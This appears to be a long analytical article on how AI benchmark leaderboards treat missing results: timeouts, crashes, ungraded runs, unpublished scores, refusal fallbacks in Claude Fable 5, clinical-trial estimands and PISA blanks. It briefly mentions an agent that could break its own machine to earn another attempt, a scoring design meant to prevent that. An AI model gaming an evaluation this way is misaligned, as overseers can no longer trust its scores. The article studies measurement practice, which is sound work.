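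Timeouts are also spread unevenly across agents. In the Terminal-Bench trials, they outnumbered wrong answers among the weakest agents, including Terminus-2 running Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4 mini. Suppose such an agent passes 20 of 100 trials, gets 20 wrong and times out on 60. Its pass rate is 20 percent if timeouts count as failures and 50 percent if the tester discards them. Discarding timeouts would add almost nothing to the score of a strong agent that rarely times out, so it would raise the weakest agents' scores the most.

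### Three benchmarks, three rules

Published benchmarks disagree about what to do with these results.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, test agents on repairing and maintaining computer systems, with three attempts at each of 12 tasks. They try again if the setup fails before the agent begins, but every attempt counts once the agent has begun. If an attempt times out or crashes, they grade the state it leaves the system in. A missing attempt scores zero. An attempt that leaves the system too damaged to grade also scores zero, because otherwise an agent could get another try by breaking its own machine.

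In *Group of Skills*, Zeng, Huo and colleagues (2026) compare ways of choosing skills for an agent. They drop infrastructure failures from the average and count timeouts as failures. On the SkillsBench tasks, they dropped 7 to 11 of each method's 1,566 runs, which could change its average by less than one point even in the worst case. Timeouts were about ten times as common, at 94 to 114 runs per method, so the decision to count them affects the averages far more. On the other two benchmarks, they reran environment failures and had no missing results.

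Li and colleagues repeat unscored and rate-limited runs on SkillsBench until they have three results for each task. They count a timeout as a failure, but only if they have no finished run to replace it. The final table has no gaps, but this rule can favour an agent that often runs out of time. An agent that finishes only half of its runs and passes 40 percent of those has a pass rate of 20 percent if timeouts count as failures, but about 40 percent if finished runs replace all the timeouts.

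Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It passes 40, gets 20 wrong, times out on 25 with nothing correct to show, and loses 15 to crashes that leave nothing to grade after it has started work. These are its scores under each rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InfraBench | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Group of Skills | 40 of 85 | 47% |
| SkillsBench, if every lost or timed-out run gets a finished replacement | 40 of 60 | 67% |

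The last row assumes that replacement runs pass as often as the original finished ones. The actual score could be lower, since some tasks may time out every time. An agent that has no crashes or timeouts and passes 50 of 100 runs would get the same score under all three rules, so it would beat this agent under the first two and lose to it under the third. The right rule depends on what the score is for, but scores produced under different rules shouldn't be ranked together.

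### Runs that the grader never scored

A leaderboard can also apply a rule without anyone noticing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models in different harnesses. In one HAL benchmark, an agent changes airline bookings for a simulated customer. The grader runs only when the conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent uses a tool that closes the case, such as one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal.

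HAL's general-purpose harness, Generalist, often sent a closing message and exited, usually before the simulated customer could send the stop signal. Without that signal, the grader never ran and HAL recorded a zero. The grader ran on 51 percent of Generalist's conversations, compared with 98 percent for Tool-Calling, a harness built for the benchmark. The ungraded conversations had a median of nine actions, far below any limit, so they had not run out of steps.

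Liu replayed the saved actions and graded them by the benchmark's own rule, without running any agent again. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 percent. Tool-Calling's accuracy barely changed, so its published lead of 13 points became a tie. Across the 27 saved runs of the two harnesses, 48 of the 351 pairs of runs switched order. The effect on individual models was smaller. Generalist had trailed Tool-Calling for eight of the nine models tested in both harnesses, and it still trailed for seven after the regrading. The order reversed only for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

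Most of the gain came from tasks that require the agent to leave the database unchanged. An agent can pass these by doing very little, so not all of the gain is evidence of skill. The same is true for Tool-Calling, so the comparison is fair. But tasks that require a change are a better test of whether agents had done real work in conversations that were scored zero. On those tasks, Generalist's score rose from 28 to 33 percent, and in all 23 newly passing conversations the agent had made the required change.

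Dropping the ungraded conversations would also have been wrong, because the way a conversation ended was linked to how well it had gone. If the grader also reached 51 percent of conversations on the 41 tasks, Generalist passed about 59 percent of its graded conversations and about 27 percent of the ungraded ones. Counting the ungraded conversations as zero made its score 13 points too low, and leaving them out would have made it about 16 points too high.

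HAL's maintainers confirmed the problem within five weeks and added a note that Generalist's scores are a lower bound, but they have not changed the scores. Liu suggests printing each score with the share of runs that reached the grader, which would have made the difference between 51 and 98 percent obvious.

Graders can also reject valid work that they did examine. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks, the pass rate on five of them rose from at most 15 percent to more than 50 percent, mainly because the old checks had rejected valid solutions. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs helped strong agents more. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 rose three places, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before.

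A new grader can introduce errors. Liu re-graded saved conversations from τ²-bench, a related customer-service benchmark, with a newer version of the benchmark's software. A correct, announced fix to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. But on four files of telecom results, the software failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the test without the customer's tools, so the replayed actions had no effect and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The software printed warnings about individual actions but reported no error with the final score, so anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the agents had failed.

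## What happens when only some benchmark results are published?

A model can finish every task in a benchmark and still have a gap in its public record, because nobody has to publish the score. A site that ranks models across many benchmarks must decide how to handle these gaps. If a developer leaves out the benchmarks on which its model did badly, a simple average of the published scores will overrate the model. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this happened, since an unpublished bad score looks the same as a test that nobody ran.

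### Who fills in the public table

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected public results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, as of June 4, 2026. A table of every model on every benchmark would have about 3.7 million cells, and only 49,865 of them (1.4 percent) have results, an average of fewer than nine benchmarks per model. Famous models have many more, and GPT-5 has results on 118. Most of the empty cells are probably harmless, because few people have a reason to run a small model from 2023 on a benchmark from 2026.

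For 98.2 percent of the filled cells, only one party has reported a result. Most results come from outsiders rather than the models' developers. Outsiders supplied 87 percent of GPT-5's results. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, 95.5 percent of the models have scores only from outsiders. Developers are the sole source for 15.1 percent of the results on agent benchmarks, 12.5 percent on general ones and 0.8 percent on safety ones. The true developer-only shares may be somewhat higher, since the collection draws heavily on existing leaderboards and may miss scores that appear only in launch announcements.

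The 98.2 percent figure therefore shows how rarely anyone checks a published score, since only 180 cells have results from both the developer and an outsider. Checking matters because different organisations' scores on the same measure differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 94 of the 181 cases they could compare. GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, range from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

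The figure is a poor measure of selection, which occurs when somebody obtains scores and withholds them. If one independent tester ran every model on every benchmark and published all the results, every cell would have a single source, but there would be no selection. To measure selection, researchers would need to know which tests developers ran, and the public table doesn't record that.

A score may even be missing because the model is strong. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Several leading models already score above 90 percent on MMLU, so the test barely distinguishes them, and their developers now favour harder benchmarks. The same study notes that cost or marketing could also explain a missing score.

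A leaderboard row with no missing scores can also mislead. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying in an interview that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If so, the scores in Llama 4's row did not all come from the same model.

### Averages and last places

Suppose four models have these scores on two benchmarks:

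| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 88% | 38% | 63% |
| B | 82% | 27% | 54.5% |
| C | 73% | 18% | 45.5% |
| D | 62% | 12% | 37% |

If B's developer doesn't publish the hard score and a site averages the available scores, B's average rises to 82 percent. B moves from second place to first, 19 points ahead of A. D could gain 25 points in the same way, which would put it within a point of A.

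If B leaves out the easy benchmark instead, its average falls to 27 percent and it drops to last place. A developer that stops reporting MMLU because the test has become too easy will lower its model's average on any site that still counts MMLU for older models.

A site could instead rank the models on each benchmark, put any missing model last, and average the places. If B's score on the hard benchmark is missing, B comes second on the easy benchmark and fourth on the hard one, for an average place of 3. C comes third and second, for an average of 2.5, so it overtakes B. This method is too harsh on B unless B would have come last on the hard benchmark. It also penalises every model that nobody has tested yet, including new models and those from small labs.

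*Ranking with Confidence* (Zhang, 2026) criticises the same rule in elections, where it treats voters who don't know a candidate as if they disliked that candidate. Zhang's alternative compares each pair only where both have results. It calculates the share of these comparisons that each one wins, then adds up each one's shares against all its rivals. In the example, B beats C and D on the easy benchmark and loses to A, so it returns to second place.

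This works if the benchmarks that two models share are a fair sample of all the benchmarks. If B had scored 8 percent on the hard benchmark, its full average would be 45 percent, just below C's, but Zhang's method would still rank it above C. The method also cannot compare two models that share no benchmarks, and such pairs must be common in a table with fewer than nine results per model.

Another approach is to use only benchmarks that several developers report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) chooses which benchmarks to check for faults this way, keeping those that appear in at least two of five recent release reports. This rule excludes benchmarks that only one developer favours, but it can't recover those that every developer avoids.

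### Combining partial rankings

Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* that there was no established way to rank language systems that lacked scores for whole tasks. Their method uses only the order of the systems on each benchmark, so it can combine measures with different scales.

For each benchmark, it starts with the order of the models that have scores. It then considers every complete ranking of all the models that keeps this order. If B is absent from the hard benchmark, there are four such rankings, because B can go above A, between A and C, between C and D, or below D. B is above A in one of the four, above C in two and above D in three. In general, if k models have scores, an absent model is above the one in place r in this share of the rankings:

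r / (k + 1)

The last step is to add up each model's shares over all its rivals and all the benchmarks. The total is the number of wins the model would expect if all these rankings were equally likely, and the model with the highest total comes first. This is a version of the Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place. These are the totals for the four models:

| Absent from the hard benchmark | A | B | C | D | Order |
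| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| B or C | 5.75 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | A, B, C, D |
| A | 4.5 | 4.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 | B, A, C, D |
| D | 5.75 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | A, B, D, C |

A model with no score on a benchmark gets half of the available points, here 1.5 out of 3, regardless of its other scores. The method assumes that a missing score reveals nothing about the model. The best model therefore loses points when its score is missing and the worst model gains them, even if the omission is accidental. D's developer would still have a reason to hide the model's score on the hard benchmark.

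Himmi and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example that has ten systems, four types of language task and 18 of the 40 scores missing. A plain average puts system M7 first because of a single score, on a type of task where every system did well. The new method puts M0 first, which is more sensible, since M0 had the top score on all three types of task where it had results. But it ranks M5, which had no scores, above M4, M8 and M9, which had some.

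The researchers tested their method against plain averaging by deleting scores at random from real benchmark collections and comparing each method's rankings before and after. With roughly 5 to 40 percent of the scores missing, their method's rankings stayed closer to the original order, with a correlation more than 10 points higher. Random deletion is the easiest case, however, and the test doesn't show how well the method would work if developers withheld their worst scores.

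### One scale for models and benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI combines incomplete results in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model one overall score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. Each AI model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is:

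score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

When the slope is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the benchmark as the opponent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is shallower when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty.

As with Arena's ratings, the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. The researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then use software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the published ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

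The formula can be used to estimate B's missing score on the hard benchmark. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, A's score of 88 percent implies a capability of ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. B's capability is 1.5, C's is 1 and D's is 0.5. If the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1, A's score of 38 percent puts its capability half a unit below the difficulty, so the difficulty is 2.5. The scores of C and D imply the same difficulty with that slope. B's capability is one unit below the difficulty, so the formula predicts a score of 27 percent. This matches B's true score in the first table because the example's scores follow the formula exactly.

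If B had scored 8 percent and its developer had hidden the result for that reason, the prediction would still be 27 percent. The method can handle a developer that publishes results on hard benchmarks only for its strongest models, because it accounts for capability and difficulty. But it assumes that, given capability and difficulty, the decision to publish doesn't depend on whether the model did better or worse than expected. In Rubin's terms, the scores must be missing at random.

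This assumption matters because real models have strengths and weaknesses that a single number can't describe. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Suppose a model performs at a level of 1.8 on coding and 1.2 on images. If its developer publishes only coding scores, the estimate will be 1.8 instead of about 1.5. The best models' capabilities rose by about 0.55 units a year, so that 0.3-unit error equals more than six months of progress.

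The researchers had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19 percent of the possible scores. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, which gives developers less control over which results appear. The researchers dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so a developer that publishes almost nothing may get no estimate. When a model had several results from different test settings, they kept the highest. This can favour models that people have tested more often, for the same reason that the best of several Arena ratings tends to be too high.

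Leaving out benchmarks at random made little difference to the overall trend. Across 100 random selections, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Like the random deletions by Himmi and colleagues, this check doesn't cover cases where results are missing because of their scores.

### A test for selective reporting

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train for particular benchmarks or choose which scores to report. They classed a benchmark as developer-reported if any of eight leading developers had ever reported a score on it. Using only benchmarks created since 2024, they estimated the models' capabilities from nine developer-reported benchmarks, and again from ten others. The developer-reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, or between two and three months of progress.

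To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap between them. They repeated this test many times, using different benchmarks to fix the scale. The real gap was not statistically significant. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, which means that random groups produced a gap at least as large as the real one about a fifth of the time.

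This is only weak evidence that developers report fairly, because 19 benchmarks are too few to detect a modest effect. A rough calculation from the average p-value suggests that the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of about 0.3 to 0.4 units, which is more than half a year of progress. GPT-5 led o3 and Grok 4 by only 0.14 units, so the test could easily have missed an effect large enough to reorder the top models.

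The test is also poorly suited to finding inflation that affects all models equally. The software estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores, so if every model did better on the published benchmarks, those benchmarks would look easier and the estimated capabilities would barely change. Such inflation wouldn't alter the ranking. The test could also miss unequal inflation, which would alter the ranking, because it averages over all the models and one developer's gains could cancel another's losses.

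The test also doesn't measure what each developer left out. If seven developers publish a score on some benchmark and the eighth hides a bad one, the benchmark still counts as published. A more direct test would take the benchmarks that a developer omitted for a model and compare outsiders' scores on them with the formula's predictions. If the scores were consistently lower than predicted, and more so for some developers than others, that would be good evidence of selective reporting.

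The published test covers models only up to about GPT-5. Developers have since changed which benchmarks they report, so the result may not hold for 2026. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, funded the research and employs two of its five authors.

### Gaps in safety reports

Missing results are more dangerous in safety reports, where readers may assume that a model passed any test the report doesn't mention. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported tests of whether o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It used a checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped to write.

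All of the reports failed to meet the same seven of the checklist's 23 criteria. For example, none included a sample test question, a full account of how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities, or a clear statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports available in spring 2025. Some other companies had published no report for their leading models, or too little to compare.

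Some omissions made the results hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

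OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 percent, on a virology test in which the model picks one right answer. On a harder version, in which the model has to find all the right answers, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The easier version didn't show this improvement in a potentially dangerous ability. The test's creators recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so OpenAI's use of the easier version doesn't suggest that it was trying to hide anything.

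A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities suggests that the model could do harm, so a developer may be tempted to withhold it. A developer may also leave out a result for security reasons, or because it never ran the test. A reader can't tell which of these happened, and none of them shows that the model is safe. Even a low published score may understate what the model can do, because better prompts or tools might have raised it. Outsiders can't always check the scores either, because some tests are private, such as a set of 33 questions about bioweapons that Anthropic used to test Opus 4.

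## What should a score count when a result is missing?

The three benchmark rules for failed runs gave one agent scores of 40, 47 and 67 percent on the same 100 attempts. All three scores were calculated correctly, but each rule measures something different. Nobody can tell which results are missing until the leaderboard's maintainers state what the score is meant to measure. A crashed run counts as a failure if the score is meant to show how often a user gets a finished job, but as missing data if it is meant to show how well the agent works on a reliable machine.

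Statisticians call the quantity that a score is meant to estimate its estimand. In November 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common rules for drug trials, adopted a guideline on estimands. The European Medicines Agency published it in Europe as *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020). Under the guideline, researchers should define the estimand before they design a trial, then decide what data to collect and how to analyse them.

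### Events that change what a result means

The guideline's main new term is "intercurrent event", which means an event after treatment begins that affects whether an outcome exists or how to interpret it. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug, switch to another one, or die. The guideline distinguishes these events from missing data. If a patient stops the drug after four months but still visits the clinic at twelve, researchers can measure the outcome and must decide whether to use it. If the patient leaves the study altogether, a measurement the researchers wanted is missing. If the patient dies, the later outcome doesn't exist, so it isn't missing data.

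Refusals, timeouts and crashes are the intercurrent events of a leaderboard because they happen after a run begins and determine whether there is an answer to grade. Lost log files and tests that nobody ran are missing data, and redefining the score can't replace them. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

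Telling the two apart requires a record of why each result is missing. The guideline mentions patients listed as "loss to follow-up" who had stopped treatment because it wasn't working. Logging a refused question only as "no output" hides the reason in the same way.

### Five ways to count an interrupted run

The guideline describes five strategies for dealing with an intercurrent event, and each one defines a different estimand.

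Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers use the final measurement regardless of what happened during treatment. If a pain trial allows extra painkillers, patients' final pain scores count whether or not they took any, so the trial compares the drugs together with the extra painkillers. A leaderboard that follows this strategy scores whatever the service delivers, including an answer from a backup model. The strategy can't be used when a patient has died or a service returns nothing, because there is no final result.

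A composite strategy makes the event that caused the missing result part of the outcome. A patient who stops treatment because the drug is toxic counts as a treatment failure, and a model that refuses a question gets a zero. Scoring refusals as zero suits most tests of ability, but on a test of harmful requests, a refusal would count as a success.

Hypothetical strategies estimate what would have happened without the event. Researchers may want to know how patients would have done if no extra painkillers had been available. On a leaderboard, the equivalent is the score an agent would have had if the server had not failed. The guideline says that researchers must describe the imagined situation exactly. It also says there is little value in some questions, such as how patients would have done if they had kept taking a drug they could not tolerate, since being unable to tolerate a drug is itself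 evidence that it won't help them. It is easy to imagine the server not failing, because the developer can fix it. "If the model had not refused" is much vaguer. It could mean that the developer removed a safety filter, that the user reworded the question, or that the model guessed more readily, and each of these could produce a different score.

The while on treatment strategy uses results only up to the event. For a drug that relieves the symptoms of a terminal illness, researchers can measure symptoms for as long as each patient lives. For an agent, a tester can count the steps it had completed when time ran out, or the files it had wrongly deleted. The guideline advises particular care when the event is more common under one treatment, and recommends publishing such results together with how long patients stayed on treatment. The same care is needed with agents. Suppose two agents each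 have a 5 percent chance per hour of deleting something important, but one gives up after an hour and the other works for four. The first does damage in 5 percent of its runs and the second in 19 percent, only because the second works longer.

The principal stratum strategy changes which patients count. For example, researchers may want to know whether a vaccine makes an infection milder in people who would catch it even if vaccinated. They can't just compare the infected people in each group, because the vaccine would have protected some of the infected people in the unvaccinated group. The equivalent for two models is to compare them only on tasks that both would complete.

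It is easier to identify the tasks that two models would both complete than the patients who would complete a trial on either treatment. Two models can attempt the same task, but each patient usually gets only one treatment, so nobody can observe how that person would have responded to the other. Still, a model that finishes a task once may time out on the next attempt, so a single run of each model is only a rough guide to which tasks both would complete.

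Comparing each pair of models only on the tasks both answered also may not produce an overall ranking. Suppose a leaderboard has only biology, chemistry and security tasks, and model A refuses all the biology tasks, B all the chemistry tasks and C all the security tasks. A and B can then be compared only on security, B and C only on biology, and A and C only on chemistry. A could beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and there is no task on which to compare all three.

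People who use leaderboards for different purposes need different strategies, and each strategy needs different data:

| Strategy | Who needs it | What the public log must contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment policy | A customer buying the service as sold | A graded final result for every task |
| Composite | A customer who needs this particular model to do the job | The result and the reason each run ended |
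| Hypothetical | A company that will run the model on its own, more reliable servers | Fresh runs of the failed tasks, or good evidence that the failures were accidental |
| While on treatment | A person supervising an agent on long jobs | Timed records of progress and mistakes |
| Principal stratum | A researcher comparing the skill of two models | Both models' results on each task, ideally from several runs |

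An ordinary log with one graded result per task is often enough to compute the first two scores. The hypothetical score is the hardest to get from public data after a refusal, because only someone with access to an unfiltered version of the model can repeat the run. If researchers can't reliably estimate the quantity they care about most, the guideline notes that a treatment policy result may be a more acceptable basis for decisions. It recommends also publishing the preferred estimate and discussing its limits.

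A score can also combine strategies. Zeng and colleagues counted timeouts as failures, which is a composite strategy, and dropped infrastructure failures, which is an attempt at a hypothetical one. Dropping those runs works only if they would have gone about as well as the others.

### When another model gives the answer

This choice came to matter at the top of the rankings with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra filters for risky questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers). When a filter blocks a question, the service can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with this fallback on. It scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, ranking first, about five points ahead of the best model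 from any other developer.

Other evaluators scored the blocked questions differently. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself, and at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones. Fable 5 ranked much lower when evaluators counted refusals as failures.

One set of answers can give all these results. For example, a service gets 60 of 100 questions right on its own and blocks eight, and its backup model gets four of those eight right. A rival answers all 100 and gets 62 right, including six of the eight the service blocked.

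| Treatment of the eight blocked questions | Service | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the backup model's answers | 64% | 62% |
| Count them as failures | 60% | 62% |
| Leave them out for both | 65% | 61% |
| Estimate the main model's unfiltered answers | 60% to 68% | 62% |

The first row is a treatment policy score, which is what Artificial Analysis publishes. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* accurately labels the entry "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". The score measures how good the answers are when the two models work together, not how good Fable 5's own model or Mythos 5 is. A customer who uses Fable 5 without the fallback needs the second row.

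Even customers who use the fallback may encounter it less often than it occurred in the benchmark. Anthropic said it occurs in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Artificial Analysis found it in about 8 percent of the index's tasks, mainly science questions. On GDPval-AA, a test of practical work tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the rate at 2 percent. So the index gives the backup model more weight than many customers would.

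How an index scores 8 percent of its tasks can change the order of close competitors. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which does not reroute questions about biology or chemistry, the leading scores were 61 for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 with fallback and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the index were a plain average over tasks, and the fallback still handled 8 percent of them and got half right. Counting refusals as failures would then lower Fable 5's score by four points and put it below GPT-5.6 Sol. If the unfiltered Fable 5 would have solved five of every eight blocked tasks, compared with the fallback's four, counting those results instead would tie it with Opus 5. The index is a weighted average of several benchmarks, so these figures are only rough estimates.

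The labels have since become less specific. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranked that model first with 65 points under the name "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)". A reader can't tell from this name which model answered the blocked questions, and Anthropic could change the default later. For the previous version, Artificial Analysis (2026) stated in its announcement that the default was Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 and that the fallback produced about 4 percent of the output tokens. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 8 percent, which is a share of tasks, because some answers are far longer than others.

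### Blank answers in school tests

School testing has an older version of this dispute. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) distinguishes two kinds of blank in PISA, its international test of 15-year-olds. A question counts as omitted if the pupil left it blank but answered a later one in the same group, and as "not reached" if the pupil answered neither that question nor any after it in the group.

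The OECD's sample output for one mathematics question suggests that omissions are far from random. Of the 847 pupils who reached the question, 227 (27 percent) left it blank. Pupils earned 46 percent of the available marks if blanks count as zero, and 62 percent if blanks are excluded. Those who left the question blank averaged 2.3 points on the whole group of questions, compared with 2.9 for those who answered it wrongly and 7.6 for those who got full marks on it.

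PISA still scores omitted questions as wrong. Until 2015 it also scored unreached questions as wrong (Robitzsch, 2021, *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*). Since then it has left them out of the scoring and used the share of questions a pupil didn't reach as background information when estimating ability, much as it uses facts about the pupil's home.

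Either rule can reward the wrong behaviour. If a blank counts as wrong, a pupil loses nothing by guessing, and a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. If blanks are ignored, a country can raise its average by telling pupils to skip questions they can't answer. Robitzsch rejects methods that ignore blanks for this reason. One compromise he tests gives a blank on a four-option question a quarter of a mark, the average score for a blind guess. It produced country averages close to those from counting blanks as wrong.

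Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier argue against scoring blanks as wrong because it mixes ability with working speed and willingness to answer. They think PISA should report the three separately. Freie Universität Berlin, where Pohl works, notes in its summary of their argument that country rankings can change depending on the weight given to each.

Robitzsch scored the 2018 PISA mathematics results of 45 countries using different methods for handling blank answers, to measure how much they changed. Sweden, which had the highest share of unreached questions, averaged 491.8 when every blank counted as wrong. Its average rose to 499.7 under a method like PISA's current one, and to 501.3 when he ignored all blanks. Ireland had few blanks, and its rank ranged from 15th to 23rd depending on the method. A typical country moved by only two or three places. Still, a country's results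 differed between methods by five points on average, more than twice the usual standard error from sampling pupils.

Robitzsch also compared how well the methods fitted the data. In 35 of the 45 countries, counting blanks as wrong fitted better than a method that assumes blanks are unrelated to whether the pupil knew the answer, among pupils with the same ability and general willingness to answer. A flexible method, which lets the chance of a blank depend on whether the pupil would have been right, fitted best in 44 countries. This is reasonable evidence that pupils skip what they don't know, especially when they have to write their own answer, but it isn't proof, because the comparison relies on assumptions about the missing answers. Robitzsch thinks fit should matter less than whether a country can manipulate the scoring rule.

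That concern applies more strongly to AI leaderboards. Pupils have little personal stake in PISA, whereas a developer benefits from a high rank, often knows the scoring rule in advance, and can train a model to guess or decline to answer, whichever scores better.

### Which comparisons the data can support

Once a leaderboard has chosen an estimand, its records may still not cover it. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, turns this into a check on public records, published in September. The procedure begins by stating the mix of tasks that a score should represent. It then finds the common support, meaning the kinds of task on which every model being compared has at least one result:

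common support = {x : n(a, x) > 0 for every model a}

Here n(a, x) is the number of results that model a has on tasks of kind x. If the chosen mix includes anything outside this set, the comparison requires guessing the missing results.

AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 recorded runs by four web-browsing agents, fails the check. Llama 3.3 has no runs on VisualWebArena, the part that requires understanding images, so no ranking of all four agents can include it. Huang drops that part and gives the other three equal weight. The order stays the same, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, but every score falls, Claude's from 33.9 to 30.0 percent. The new ranking leaves out visual web tasks, so a reader who needs an agent for visual work can't use it to judge Llama.

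Comparing systems only on tasks for which they all have results can leave very little to compare. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench had 44 public submissions, but only 18 covered its banking tasks. Huang's main comparison needed results for each task, so he could use only four systems, on three of the four subjects.

The check also has a weakness, because a single result counts as coverage. Model B from the 100-task example has results on ten hard tasks, so it would pass even if it had left the other thirty blank because it was failing them.

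After checking coverage, Huang gives each pair of models one of five labels. The procedure goes down this list and stops at the first label that applies:

| Label | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Unsupported | At least one of the two has no results on part of the chosen mix |
| Verifier-sensitive | Expert graders and an automatic grader favour different models |
| Underpowered | The margin of error includes a tie, or the gap is under two points |
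| Target-sensitive | Moving to the chosen mix reverses the order, or clearly changes the gap by more than two points |
| Stable | None of the above |

In simulations where Huang knew the right label, the procedure found it at least 95 percent of the time. Real data included examples of several labels. On AgentRewardBench, expert graders ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while GPT-4o-mini, used as an automatic grader, ranked GPT-4o first.

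SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks unevenly from 12 software projects, and Huang's chosen mix gives each project equal weight. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten submissions, five were stable, one was target-sensitive and 39 were underpowered. The five stable results are doubtful as a group, because if all ten submissions were equally good, about two of 45 separate 95 percent intervals would still exclude a tie by chance. Huang therefore also calculated simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to cover all 45 true gaps at once 95 percent of the time. With these, no pair had a clear winner.

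Equal weighting causes part of the uncertainty, because a project with few tasks counts as much as one with many. One of the two joint leaders scores 79.2 percent on the original tasks and 76.8 percent under equal weighting, where its interval runs from 69.0 to 83.3 and is about twice as wide. A submission that was slightly behind it moves ahead with 78.0 percent, but the two intervals overlap almost completely. Readers who care only about the original mix of tasks should therefore not treat the figure of 39 as exact. The broader finding also holds for that mix, since Xu and colleagues kept the original weights and could not separate the top 13 entries.

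More tasks wouldn't necessarily settle the 39 pairs. Huang labels any gap under two points "underpowered", however precise the measurement, because such a small difference rarely matters in practice. A buyer who cares a lot about solving one more task in a hundred would need a smaller threshold and far more data.

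## Can weighting or imputation repair an incomplete leaderboard?

Weighting and imputation can correct a score if the record contains whatever explains why results are missing and includes at least some results of every kind the score should cover. For example, they can correct the score when a developer ran only a sample of the hard tasks. Estimating how a retired model would have done on new questions requires strong assumptions about that model.

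### Counting some results more than once

An ordinary average counts every result equally. Mansournia and Altman, in *Inverse probability weighting*, point out that this is sometimes the wrong choice. Inverse probability weighting counts each observed result more heavily the less likely it was to be observed. Let R_i equal 1 if a model attempted task i and 0 if it didn't, let Y_i equal 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let π_i be the chance of an attempt. Then:

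weighted score = sum of (R_i × Y_i / π_i) ÷ sum of (R_i / π_i)

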